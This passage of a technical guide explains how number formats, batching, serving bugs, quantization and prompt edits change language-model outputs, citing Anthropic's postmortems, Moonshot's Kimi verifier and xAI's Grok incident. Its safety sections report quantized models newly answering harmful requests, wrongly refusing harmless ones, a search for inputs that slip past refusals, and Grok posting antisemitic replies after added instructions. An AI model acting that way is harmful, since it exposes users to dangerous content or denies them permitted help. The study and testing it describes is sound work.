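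Rounding also makes a sum depend on the order of addition. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Just above 1, bf16 numbers are about 0.0078 apart, so adding either small number to 1 gives 1, and adding the other afterwards still gives 1. But if the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, which is more than half that gap, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. In fp32, both orders give the same result.

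### Batch size and other shortcuts

A model's scores come from long sums, which the chip splits into parts. How it splits them can depend on the type of chip, the number of chips sharing the model, and the batch size (the number of requests the server processes together).

Researchers disagree about why the same prompt can give different answers on the same server. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the unpredictable order in which parallel threads run. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, disputes this, arguing that the operations in an ordinary model run give identical results whenever the whole batch is identical. But the batch size varies with how many other people are using the server.

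The lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 said that the physicist was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City". When the lab switched to routines that add in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. These routines were slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, they took 42 seconds instead of 26, even after some work to speed them up.

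Later experiments fit the lab's explanation. *Factorized Context Attention* (2026) found that a batched run repeated exactly, but changing the batch size from eight to one altered five or six of 225 answers, depending on the method. A tester who runs the same prompts twice on a quiet server may therefore see repeatable results that users of a busy server will not get.

Other ways of speeding up a server have similar effects. *Vega-Fafnir* (Khan and R, 2026) compared several methods with plain decoding, which generates one token at a time, using a small Qwen model in bf16. The model generated up to 128 tokens for each of 150 prompts.

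| Method | Prompts with different output |
|---|---|
| Plain decoding, run again | 0 of 60 |
| Checking four guessed tokens at once (speculative decoding) | 90 of 150 |
| Padding the prompt with filler tokens | 102 of 150 |
| Processing four prompts together | 104 of 150 |

Wherever the texts diverged, the top token's score had been ahead of the second-highest by 0.375 or less, which is three bf16 steps for scores between 16 and 32. Only about 11 percent of positions were that close. If a tester sees a token change where the lead was large, that suggests a cause other than ordinary rounding.

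Updating the serving software can also change the rounding. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) compares two standard ways to compute attention, the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones. The scores agreed to within 0.0001 in fp32, but in bf16 the chosen token changed on 8 percent of prompts. Using the same order of addition for every batch size doesn't solve the problem if the number of chips also changes. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) reports that Qwen3-8B, run in 12 configurations on the 30 competition maths problems of AIME'24, gave 12 different outputs for every problem. Routines insensitive to batch size reduced this to about eight, and adding routines insensitive to the number of chips reduced it to one.

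### Different text and worse text

Yuan and colleagues measured how these differences affect test scores. They tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that reasons at length before it answers, on AIME'24 in 12 configurations, which combined two types of GPU (the chips that run most language models), two GPU counts and three batch sizes. The standard deviation of its accuracy across the configurations was 9.15 percentage points in bf16 and zero in fp32.

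That figure is not evidence that one GPU made the model worse. Each AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, and if a model had an even chance of solving each of 30 problems, luck alone would give its score a standard deviation of 9.1 points. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's bf16 scores varied by only 1.04 points. So changing the hardware seems to have had much the same effect as rerunning the model. A team that ran 30 problems once on each machine could easily mistake this variation for a loss of quality on one of them.

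Two outputs can also differ in wording and be equally good. Du and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-3B wrote identical text in bf16 and fp16 for only 26.2 percent of a set of programming problems, but for 97.6 percent of them, the two programs either both worked or both failed.

On maths the same model was less stable. It solved 27 of 100 problems in bf16 and 28 in fp16, but it solved nine of them only in bf16 and ten only in fp16, so the result changed for 19 problems. For Llama-3.2-3B, which solved 66 percent, the result changed for only 2 percent. A team should therefore compare answers request by request, particularly when an individual user depends on the answer.

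### Anthropic's three faults in August 2025

Faults in serving software can do more harm than rounding, and they can be hard to notice. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three that overlapped in August and early September of that year. The company ran its Claude models on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, and had what it calls strict equivalence standards, meant to give users the same quality on all three.

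The first fault began on 5 August. Anthropic had set up servers for an upcoming version of Claude Sonnet 4 that could read up to a million tokens at once, and its routing software sent some ordinary requests to them by mistake. At first this affected about 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, Anthropic made a routine change to how it balanced traffic between servers, which unintentionally sent more short requests to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests.

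Misrouting also affected some users more than others, because once a user had reached a wrong server, follow-up messages were likely to go to the same one. About 30 percent of the people who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted. Misrouting peaked at 0.18 percent of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004 percent on Google's.

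The second fault came from a wrong setting that Anthropic deployed to its TPU servers on 25 August. The setting occasionally caused the models to give a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely. Some people who wrote in English saw Thai or Chinese characters in the answers, and some code the models wrote contained obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic reversed the change.

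The third fault was in the step that discards very unlikely tokens before Claude chooses one. In December 2024, Anthropic had found that its TPU software sometimes discarded the most likely token when the temperature was 0, and had added a workaround. In August 2025, engineers traced the problem to mixed number formats. The model computed probabilities in bf16, but the compiler, which translates the software into instructions for the chip, moved some operations to fp32 for speed. Different parts of the program could then identify different tokens as the most likely.

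Anthropic rewrote this part of the software in late August and removed the workaround because it believed it had fixed the cause. But the workaround had also been hiding a second problem. To find the most likely tokens quickly, the software used an approximate operation that was supposed to risk errors only among unlikely ones. A compiler fault sometimes made this operation return completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. Whether the fault appeared also depended on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were switched on.

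Anthropic confirmed the fault on Haiku 3.5 and rolled back the change on 4 September. It rolled back the change for Opus 3 on 12 September after users reported matching symptoms, and for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although it could not reproduce the fault there. It then replaced the approximate operation with an exact one and accepted a small loss of speed.

### Why the usual checks missed the faults

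Anthropic had run benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements. Its engineers had also made spot checks and released changes to small canary groups first. The company says its evaluations missed what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake.

Roughly calculated, the first fault could have had little effect on a benchmark in early August. If misrouting had made half of the affected answers wrong, the overall score would have fallen by 0.4 percentage points, which is less than the standard error of about 0.9 points on a 1,000-question test that a model gets 90 percent right. At the worst hour, under the same assumption, the score would have fallen by 8 points, which such a test would detect only if its questions passed through the same routing as users' requests. Anthropic has since said that it will run quality evaluations continuously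 on its production systems to catch errors of this kind.

User reports were hard to interpret because each fault caused different symptoms on different platforms. Anthropic's privacy controls also limited which conversations its engineers could read. When complaints increased sharply on 29 August, the company did not immediately connect them to that day's routine traffic change.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* quotes a software engineer, Mike Hearn, who was struck by "the apparent absence of unit tests", which check one small piece of a program in isolation. For the third fault, engineers could feed stored lists of scores to the token-selection code and confirm that it never discards the most likely token. This test has a definite right answer, so statistical noise cannot hide a failure. But the engineers would have to run it on TPUs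 at many batch sizes, because the fault appeared only in some configurations.

### The Kimi vendor verifier

Anthropic controlled its own serving software, but when a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can run them on their own servers and sell access. Customers may then not know whether a poor answer comes from the model or the server.

After Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released its Kimi K2 Thinking model, users reported odd benchmark scores. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes a significant share of them to wrong decoding settings. Moonshot then made its own service enforce a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 when the model reasons before answering. It later tested a range of outside providers and found widespread differences from its own service. When it released Kimi K2.6, it published six checks for anyone who runs its models.

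| Check | What it involves | Fault it is meant to expose |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-verification | Confirming that the service enforces the limits on temperature, top-p and other settings | Wrong decoding settings |
| OCRBench | A five-minute test of reading text in images | A broken image pipeline |
| MMMU Pro | Questions about varied images | Errors in preparing images for the model |
| AIME2025 | Competition maths with very long answers | Faults in the cache of earlier tokens, and quantization damage that short tests hide |
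| K2VV ToolCall | Comparing when the model calls a tool and whether the call has a valid form | Tool errors, which compound in agents |
| SWE-Bench | Complete programming tasks | Failures in the whole agent |

A provider has to pass the first check before it starts the benchmarks. Moonshot did not publish its version of the last check, because it depends on a separate isolated environment. Running everything in sequence took about 15 hours on two servers with eight Nvidia H20 GPUs each, or roughly 240 GPU-hours. A provider can do that for a major change, but probably not for every weekly patch.

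Kimi's announcement gives scores only for Moonshot's own service, such as 98.4 on AIME2025, though Moonshot promises a public leaderboard for the others. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* gives a more detailed comparison. A contributor ran an earlier version of the tool-call check on vLLM, a widely used serving program, sending about 4,000 requests to an earlier model, Kimi K2.

| Configuration | Tool calls attempted | Invalid | Valid |
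|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's service | 1,286 | 0 | 1,286 |
| Moonshot's faster service | 1,301 | 0 | 1,301 |
| vLLM, first attempt | 248 | 30 | 218 |
| vLLM, after fixes | 1,325 | 318 | 1,007 |

(In its text, the same post gives 971 valid calls after the fixes.)

Most of the lost calls came from a missing marker in the model's input, not from arithmetic. Before a model reads a conversation, code called a chat template turns it into one long text, with markers that show where each speaker begins. vLLM was leaving out the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so the model often continued the conversation as plain text and never called a tool. Kimi's template accepted the option to add that marker only through a catch-all parameter, and vLLM ignores such parameters for security reasons.

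The contributor found two more problems. When an earlier message was empty, vLLM converted it to a list, and the template inserted the list's code into the prompt. vLLM also discarded some usable calls because their identifiers were not in the exact form it required. Moonshot's service avoids the second problem by renaming old identifiers before passing them to the model.

Even after the fixes, the model sometimes called tools that were not listed in the request. Moonshot's service prevents this with a component called the Enforcer, which vLLM lacked. So Moonshot's perfect record came from a configuration with both the renaming and the Enforcer, neither of which comes with the downloaded weights.

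Comparing only the total number of calls can also be misleading. After the fixes, vLLM attempted 1,325 calls and Moonshot 1,286, but the two often called tools on different requests. About 82 percent of vLLM's calls matched one in the official results, and vLLM reproduced about 85 percent of the official calls, so it made roughly 240 extra calls and missed roughly 190. The verifier combines the two percentages into their harmonic mean, called the F1 score, which was 0.836 here.

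EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, a 2,000-prompt version of this check for K2 Thinking, gives an F1 of 0.73 as a rough threshold for acceptance. If the provider and the official service make the same number of calls, the provider can pass even when 27 percent of its calls do not match the official service's. The threshold has to allow for chance, because even the official service may answer the same prompts differently on a second run at a temperature of 1.0. However, 0.73 still seems loose for an assistant that books contractors.

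Benchmark scores can differ widely between serving programs too. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Khan and R, 2026) compared five of them with the same weights and hardware and found differences of up to 16.6 percentage points.

### Quantization and safety

A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, so quantization usually changes the scores more than a new batch size does. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* found that even rounding the weights to 8 bits moved the scores by about one unit.

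Developers usually check whether a quantized model is still accurate. They also need to test separately whether it still refuses dangerous requests and answers harmless ones. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) tested five models on medical questions and on requests that violate medical ethics. With 4-bit weights, Qwen2.5-7B had the most stable accuracy, losing only 1.7 percent on one large set of medical questions. But it refused 30.7 percent of the unethical requests, down from 37.3 percent at 16 bits. The choice of model affected refusal rates more than quantization did, with rates at 16 bits ranging from 10.2 to 74.9 percent.

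According to *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026), earlier audits found that quantization weakened refusal in some models and strengthened it in others. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) measured how often small models wrongly refuse 250 harmless requests that sound dangerous. The average rate across all models hardly changed: 18.6 percent at 16 bits, 19.6 percent at 8 bits and 19.1 percent at 4 bits.

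At 4 bits, large changes in opposite directions offset each other in the average. Wrong refusals rose by 22.4 percentage points in Qwen2.5-0.5B and fell by 15.2 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a larger model from the same family. The rate also changed significantly in two other models, rising in one and falling in the other. At 8 bits, no model showed a significant change, and the largest change was 3.6 points. That is mildly reassuring about 8-bit copies, though the evidence covers only small models and wrong refusals.

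Even within one model, a total can stay steady while the results behind it change. A model keeps intermediate results for earlier tokens in a cache, which engineers can quantize separately from the weights. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) tested several models with quantized caches on 320 harmful requests. The counts below are calculated from its published percentages for a 4-bit cache.

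| Model | Refused at 16 bits | Refused at 4 bits | Newly answered | Newly refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 233 | 234 | 1 | 2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 209 | 208 | 11 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 166 | 159 | 22 | 15 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 120 | 123 | 19 | 22 |
| Mistral-7B | 114 | 107 | 23 | 16 |

Mixtral answered 19 harmful requests that it had previously refused, even though its total makes it look slightly safer. With a 3-bit cache, Llama refused more often than at 16 bits, while DeepSeek's refusal rate fell from 51.9 to 32.8 percent. At 2 bits, refusals fell sharply in all five models.

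Some of these changes might have occurred without quantization. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* points out that none of the earlier audits compared quantization with random errors of the same size. It also cites studies in which safety judgments changed with the random seed and temperature alone. A team can get a partial baseline by running the old configuration twice at different batch sizes and counting how many refusals change.

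Some requests expose the differences unusually well. *Hidden Reliability Risks in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a deliberate search for inputs that get a safe response in one number format but not in another, and the search usually found them. This is little evidence of how often ordinary users would meet such inputs, but it matters if attackers can try many wordings.

### Showing that two configurations are close enough

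Finding no significant difference between two configurations is weak evidence that they perform alike, because a small test will miss most differences. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) therefore recommends an equivalence test, in which the team first sets a margin, the largest difference it would accept, and then has to show that the true difference is smaller.

A team can do this by sending the same $n$ requests through both configurations. Let $b$ be the number that only the old one gets right and $c$ the number that only the new one gets right. The difference in accuracy and its approximate standard error, when the difference is small, are

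$$d = \frac{c-b}{n}, \qquad \text{SE} \approx \frac{\sqrt{b+c}}{n}$$

The new configuration passes if the whole 90 percent confidence interval, $d \pm 1.645 \times \text{SE}$, lies within the margin on both sides.

In the maths example from Du and colleagues, $n = 100$, $b = 9$ and $c = 10$. The difference is 1 point and the standard error about 4.4 points, so the interval runs from about −6 to +8. With a margin of 5 points, the result is inconclusive, even though the totals of 27 and 28 look almost identical. If results kept changing at the same rate and the difference stayed at 1 point, the team would need to test about 320 problems for the change to pass.

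The housing association's board allowed the rate of wrong tenancies to differ by up to one percentage point, measured on 5,000 requests. That many requests is enough for an equivalence test if the result changes on fewer than about 18 percent of them and the two totals of wrong tenancies are equal. But the board's rule compares only the two observed rates. Requiring the whole confidence interval for the difference to stay within one point would be stricter.

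*Steering Under Compression* (2026) uses a similar rule with three possible results: equivalent, meaningfully worse or inconclusive. With a margin of 3 points, the result was inconclusive for every individual model in the study. A team should expect this result and decide beforehand how to respond, such as by collecting more requests or keeping the old configuration.

A margin can also be too wide to reveal a loss. Du and colleagues used a 5-point margin to check that a repair for rounding differences did not reduce accuracy, and TinyLlama passed. But its accuracy was only 2.3 percent to begin with, so it could not have lost 5 points, and the researchers say this result should not count as evidence. The same can happen with refusals. In the clinical study, Meditron-7B refused 10.2 percent of unethical requests at 16 bits and 7.3 percent at 4 bits. A 3-point margin would accept that observed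 difference, although the model had lost more than a quarter of its refusals.

### A test sequence

The association is changing the number format and the machine together, and the 16-bit model does not fit on the new machine. The association can still measure the two effects separately by first running the 4-bit copy on the old machine. Comparing those results with the March configuration shows the effect of quantization, and comparing the 4-bit copy on both machines shows the effect of the hardware. The margins below are examples, and the association should set its own before it sees any results.

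| Order | Check | What the team runs | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Parameters | The weight file's hash, the settings in force, and the exact tokens that reach the model for 100 stored conversations | No unexplained difference |
| 2 | Tokens | 200 stored replies, with the 4-bit copy on both machines | No changed token where the old machine's leading token was more than 1.0 ahead |
| 3 | Long outputs | The 200 longest cases, eight attempts at each | Acceptable replies within 3 points; average length within 10 percent |
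| 4 | Tool calls | 2,000 stored requests, half of which need a tool | F1 at most 3 points below the March configuration's agreement with itself; at least 99 percent of calls valid |
| 5 | Refusals, for the quantized copy | 500 harmful and 500 harmless requests | Each refusal rate within 5 points; staff read every harmful request that is newly answered |

The parameter check comes first because it takes little effort and any failure makes the later results hard to interpret. The hash is needed even if the model's name is the same. *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect* (2026) notes that Ollama, a popular serving program, downloads its own version of the weights, which differ from those the other programs load. The stored conversations should include empty messages and earlier tool calls, since those caused two of the faults in vLLM. *Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM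 Inference* (2025), by Yuan and colleagues, advises people who publish a score to state the type and number of GPUs and the batch size, so the record should include these too.

For the token-level comparison, the team should give both machines the same stored reply and have them choose the next token at each position. If each machine wrote its own reply, they would be continuing different texts after the first difference, and later differences would reveal little. The team should first compare the old machine with itself at several batch sizes to see how large a lead ordinary rounding can overturn. Khan and R never saw a lead above 0.375 overturned in their main comparisons, so a threshold of 1.0 leaves some room. The team should record both the scores and the tokens the software finally chose, because Anthropic's third fault occurred after the model had computed its probabilities.

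This margin does not suit the comparison between the 16-bit and 4-bit copies, because quantization changes many more tokens. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a model with 4-bit weights differed from the original on 42.8 percent of tokens, and one with an 8-bit cache on about 40 percent. The proposed explanation is that once an error is large enough to change the choice in most cases where the leading tokens were nearly tied, further damage changes few additional tokens. If so, the number of changed tokens is a poor measure of the harm from quantization, and the team needs to judge the finished replies.

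Long outputs need a separate test because small differences have more time to take effect. Khan and R found that, with speculative decoding, 32 percent of outputs had changed by the 64th token and 60 percent by the 128th. Averaging repeated attempts makes the result steadier. Kimi runs each of AIME2025's 30 problems 32 times and averages the results, which keeps the standard error to about 0.4 points at most at its score of 98.4. In the association's test, the eight attempts at each case are not independent, so the team should average them before calculating an interval over the 200 cases.

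The tool-call test has two margins because they catch different faults. In vLLM's final run, the F1 of 0.836 was above the verifier's rough threshold, but 24 percent of the calls were invalid.

Passing all five checks before release would not have protected the association from a fault like Anthropic's misrouting, which grew after a routine traffic change. The team can repeat a short version of the parameter and tool-call checks every night on the live service. Each run should use many separate sessions, because one long session may reach the same server every time.

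## Checking a change of settings, prompts or memory handling

Editing one line of a model's instructions or accepting a new default can change what the model does, even when the weights, the machine and the serving software stay the same. These changes take minutes and often look too small to need much testing. In spring 2026 Anthropic made three such changes to Claude Code, its programming tool, and users complained for weeks before the company had traced and reversed them all.

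### How the same weights give different behaviour

A language model keeps no memory between requests. Whenever a user sends a message, the program around the model usually combines the system prompt, the conversation so far and the new message into one text, and the model calculates its next token from that text. Changing the system prompt or the rule for which earlier messages to resend therefore changes the input to the same calculation.

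Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and each step becomes part of the input for the next. A reasoning-effort setting controls how much reasoning a model writes. Lower effort is faster and cheaper but leaves less room to plan or correct a mistake.

Decoding settings take effect last, when the software picks a token. If token $i$ has the score $z_i$, its probability at temperature $T$ is

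$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose only two tokens have a realistic chance, with scores of 5 and 3. At a temperature of 1, the software picks the second token about 12 percent of the time, and at 0.5 it does so about 2 percent of the time. With top-p, the software keeps only the most likely tokens, adding them in order of probability until their total reaches the chosen value. At a temperature of 1, a top-p of 0.95 keeps both tokens here, but 0.85 keeps only the first.

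### Anthropic's changes to Claude Code

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, describes the three changes. None of them altered the models or affected the API, which developers use to access the models directly.

The first change was to reasoning effort. In February, Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in Claude Code with the default effort set to high. The model sometimes reasoned for so long that the interface seemed frozen, so on 4 March the company lowered the default to medium. In its tests, medium effort had given "slightly lower intelligence" and much less delay on most tasks, which Anthropic considered a good tradeoff. Users soon said that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people stayed on the default, and on 7 April the company reversed the change.

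InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) says that internal evaluations caught none of the three problems. Tests of the medium effort setting did detect a loss, however, and Anthropic misjudged how much it would matter. That mistake is easy to make from an average score. Suppose medium effort makes no difference to nine tasks in ten but lowers the success rate on the hardest tenth from 60 to 40 percent. The overall score falls by only 2 points, but someone who uses the tool mainly for hard problems loses a third of their successes. Anthropic has not published scores by difficulty, so it is unclear whether this happened.

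The second change concerned memory. Claude Code normally sends the model's earlier reasoning back with each request, so that the model can see why it made its previous edits. After a period of inactivity, the server deletes its cache of the earlier text and has to process the whole conversation again when the user returns. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, quoted by InfoQ, gave the extreme case of a user returning after an hour to a conversation of 900,000 tokens. On 26 March, Anthropic released a change to reduce this reprocessing. The program would delete the old reasoning once if a session had been idle for over an hour.

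Because of a bug, it kept deleting reasoning on every later turn. Each request then included only the most recent block of reasoning, and if a user sent a message while the model was using a tool, even the reasoning from the current turn was deleted. Users reported forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices. The deletions also caused cache misses, which Anthropic believes is why some people reached their usage limits unexpectedly fast.

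The faulty code had passed human and automated reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One ran only on internal servers. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the same builds customers had. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed the bug on 10 April.

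Anthropic calls idle sessions a corner case. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) disagreed in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, writing that he had 11 such sessions open and probably spent more time in them than in new ones. He is only one user, but a company can use its own logs to count how many messages follow a gap of an hour.

During the investigation, Anthropic gave the faulty code to its automated reviewer again. With access to all the relevant code, Opus 4.7 found the bug, while Opus 4.6 did not. One bug is weak evidence that the newer model is a better reviewer, especially since Anthropic does not say how many false alarms either model raised. Still, a team that relies on automated review should record which model reviews its code and what code that model can read, because the result may depend on both.

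The third change was to the system prompt. Opus 4.7 tends to write at length, so Anthropic added a line limiting the text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing showed no drop in performance. Anthropic released the line with Opus 4.7 on 16 April, and it also applied to the older Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. One evaluation in a broader set that Anthropic ran later showed a 3% drop for both Opus models, and the company removed the line on 20 April.

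Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first it could not tell the complaints apart from normal variation in feedback. From 26 March to 7 April, the lower effort and the caching bug were both live, and they affected different groups of users. InfoQ also describes an outside audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted from researching the code first towards editing it straight away. A customer with its own logs could monitor a pattern like that without knowing what the supplier had changed.

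### How much earlier reasoning matters

MiniMax (2025), a Chinese developer, measured how its M2 model performed when a program kept or discarded the reasoning from earlier turns. These are its results on four of five benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Reasoning kept | Reasoning discarded |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 69.4 | 67.2 |
| GAIA (general assistant tasks) | 75.7 | 67.9 |
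| BrowseComp (finding obscure facts online) | 44.0 | 31.4 |
| Tau² (customer service with tools) | 87 | 64 |

MiniMax published the figures because many of its customers' programs were dropping the reasoning. Often the cause was a widely used interface that had no way to send it back. A team that tested only on SWE-bench Verified would have seen little harm from this.

Other models give different results. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) found that keeping the reasoning improved Qwen3 models by only about 2 to 5 percent in conversations involving tools. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?*, found a small gain from deleting most of it. They removed the most predictable 80 percent of reasoning blocks after each step, and the average reward over 260 tasks rose from 0.699 to 0.718. They argue that old reasoning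 matters while it is the only record of a plan or conclusion, and less once the agent has put the result into code or a file. If so, the bug in Claude Code was especially damaging when it deleted reasoning in the middle of a task, before the model had recorded its plan or conclusions elsewhere.

Keeping the full conversation history can also do harm. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) ran three models through dialogues of 100 turns. Their accuracy fell from about 60 percent in the first five turns to about 10 percent after turn 20, so a five-turn test would have missed the problem. Changes in difficulty during some dialogues cannot explain the whole fall, because the models stayed accurate on the same schedule of difficulty when given a verified summary of the current state instead of the full history.

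### Removing one prompt line at a time

Anthropic measured the harm from its length limit by ablation, which means removing one component and repeating the test with everything else unchanged. If $S$ is the score with the full prompt and $S_{-i}$ the score without line $i$, the effect of the line is

$$E_i = S - S_{-i}$$

A negative effect means the line lowers the score. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises running both versions on the same tasks and comparing the results task by task, because differences in difficulty between tasks can otherwise hide the effect.

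Anthropic does not say how many tasks its evaluation contained or whether the 3% is in percentage points. A drop of 3 points is easy to miss. If removing a line changes the result on 10 percent of tasks, the standard error of a paired comparison is about 3.2 points with 100 tasks and 1.0 with 1,000. With 1,000 tasks, testing a prompt of 30 lines takes 31,000 runs for each model, 1,000 with the full prompt and 1,000 with each line removed. At the usual 5 percent significance level, one or two of the 30 lines will probably appear to have an effect even if none does. Testers can use fewer runs by removing groups of related lines first and testing single lines only where a group makes a difference. Confirming any finding on new tasks helps rule out chance effects.

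An ablation also measures a line's effect only when the other lines are present. Anthropic says the length limit caused damage "in combination with other prompt changes". If two lines both limit answer length, removing just one may change nothing, so both will look harmless.

Removing text also shortens the input, which can itself affect the results. *VibeMemBench* (2026) studied coding agents that received long records of earlier work, some of which contained stray instructions. When the researchers deleted the lines that looked like instructions, the agents succeeded on average in 0.60 more of every four attempts at a task. When they deleted the same number of other lines at random, the gain was 0.48, so most of the benefit probably came from the shorter record. A team that removes a whole block of its prompt should also test removing the same amount of other text at random.

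Some lines in a prompt make little difference. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) tested agents meant to complete tasks without using more access than they needed. The researchers ran 1,648 attempts with each prompt, on 206 tasks, using a base model and a version trained for this purpose.

| Prompt | Base model: completed safely | Trained model: completed safely |
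|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | 61.65% | 97.63% |
| Without the reminders to limit access | 60.92% | 97.63% |
| One line only | 57.95% | 97.39% |

Deleting the reminders lowered the base model's score by less than one point, which could be due to chance. The one-line prompt lowered it more, partly because that prompt also lacked instructions on how to use the tools. The trained model hardly needed the prompt. The value of a line in the prompt can therefore change completely when the weights change, so a team that replaces the model has to repeat its ablations.

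### Grok in July 2025

A changed prompt can also alter how a model treats people. On 8 July 2025 Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that replies to posts on the social network X, began posting antisemitic replies and praising Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an update to code that runs before the chatbot had added outdated instructions to its input. The company had made the update at about 11 pm Pacific time the night before.

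xAI's engineers used ablations to identify three lines as responsible. The lines were instructions not to be afraid to offend "people who are politically correct", to reflect the tone and context of the post, and to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to go along with the views already in a thread, including hate speech, when it should have refused or answered responsibly. The company disabled the chatbot on X after about 16 hours and deleted the added instructions.

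The full statement, which the web page *groks instructies* reproduces, also describes xAI's usual tests. The company evaluates a new model alone, then connects it to the chatbot and tests them together with the system prompt and tools. This update involved no new model. Comparing hashes of the system prompt might also have shown no difference, because the extra text came from another part of the program. The housing association plans to check the exact tokens that reach the model, which would catch a change like this.

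This account, which is xAI's own, explains some replies better than others. Instructions to match the tone of a thread could make a chatbot repeat an extremist's views, but Engadget reports that some replies contained Nazi references that nobody had prompted. Willison (2025) noted that within days xAI also had to adjust the prompts of its Grok 4 model. When users asked for its surname, the model searched the web and found a meme in which it had called itself "MechaHitler".

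### How far wording and decoding settings move scores

The largest recent figures come from rewording the questions themselves. *The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models with 7 to 34 billion weights on 500 problems from each of three benchmarks. Another model reworded each problem about 20 times on average, and a second discarded any version whose correct answer had changed. On grade-school maths, Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 93.4 percent with the original wording. It answered every version correctly for only 38.2 percent of problems, and at least one version correctly for 99.2 percent.

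A model that failed each of 20 versions of a problem independently 5 percent of the time would get all 20 right on only 36 percent of problems, so the 38.2 percent figure does not mean that one badly worded test would cut the score by 55 points. The effects of particular changes are more useful. Splitting a problem into a series of smaller questions turned 48.9 percent of correct answers into wrong ones, and adding blank space did the same to 11.7 percent, though rounding on the server may account for some of that 11.7 percent. Language models did all the rewording, checking and marking, and the researchers did not compare the models' judgments with people's.

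Rewording can also change the question by accident. Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, tested 23 models on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. Replacing words with synonyms lowered scores by 7.72 points on average, and rearranging the sentences lowered them by 1.64. But their example turns Maslow's "hierarchy of needs" into a "ladder of necessities". A student who knew the theory might hesitate too, so the 7.72-point drop probably overstates the effect of harmless rewording.

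Changing the instructions around a question may matter much less. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 prompt templates on seven models and six benchmarks. On one set of science questions, the standard deviation of Gemma-2's accuracy across templates was 28 percentage points under a rigid scoring rule but only 0.5 points when another model judged the answers, so most of the apparent sensitivity came from the scoring. Human markers broadly agreed with the judging model, but they found that the result changed under at least one template for 27 percent of questions.

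All these studies tried to keep the meaning the same, but Anthropic's length limit and Grok's extra instructions asked for different behaviour. A model that copes well with paraphrases can still react badly to instructions like these.

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) tested how decoding settings affect the accuracy of nine small reasoning models on maths. It varied the temperature from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and averaged over repeated runs. Accuracy moved by up to 15 percent with temperature and up to 8 percent with top-p. Changing only the random seed, the number that determines the model's random choices, gave standard deviations of 5 to 15 points on the smaller tests, so the paper recommends averaging at least ten runs.

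The best temperature may also depend on the number format. In *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026), a Qwen3 model with 32 billion weights, compressed to 2 bits, scored 60.6 percent at temperature 0 and 65.0 percent at 0.6. It got stuck in repetitive loops in 28.8 percent of its answers at 0 and 18.0 percent at 0.6. The housing association plans to keep its temperature at 0 while moving to 4 bits, so it should look for loops in the new copy's longer answers.

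A setting in a request may also have no effect. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) found that 33 of 205 models offered no control over temperature. Most of these rejected the setting with an error, but a few silently ignored it.

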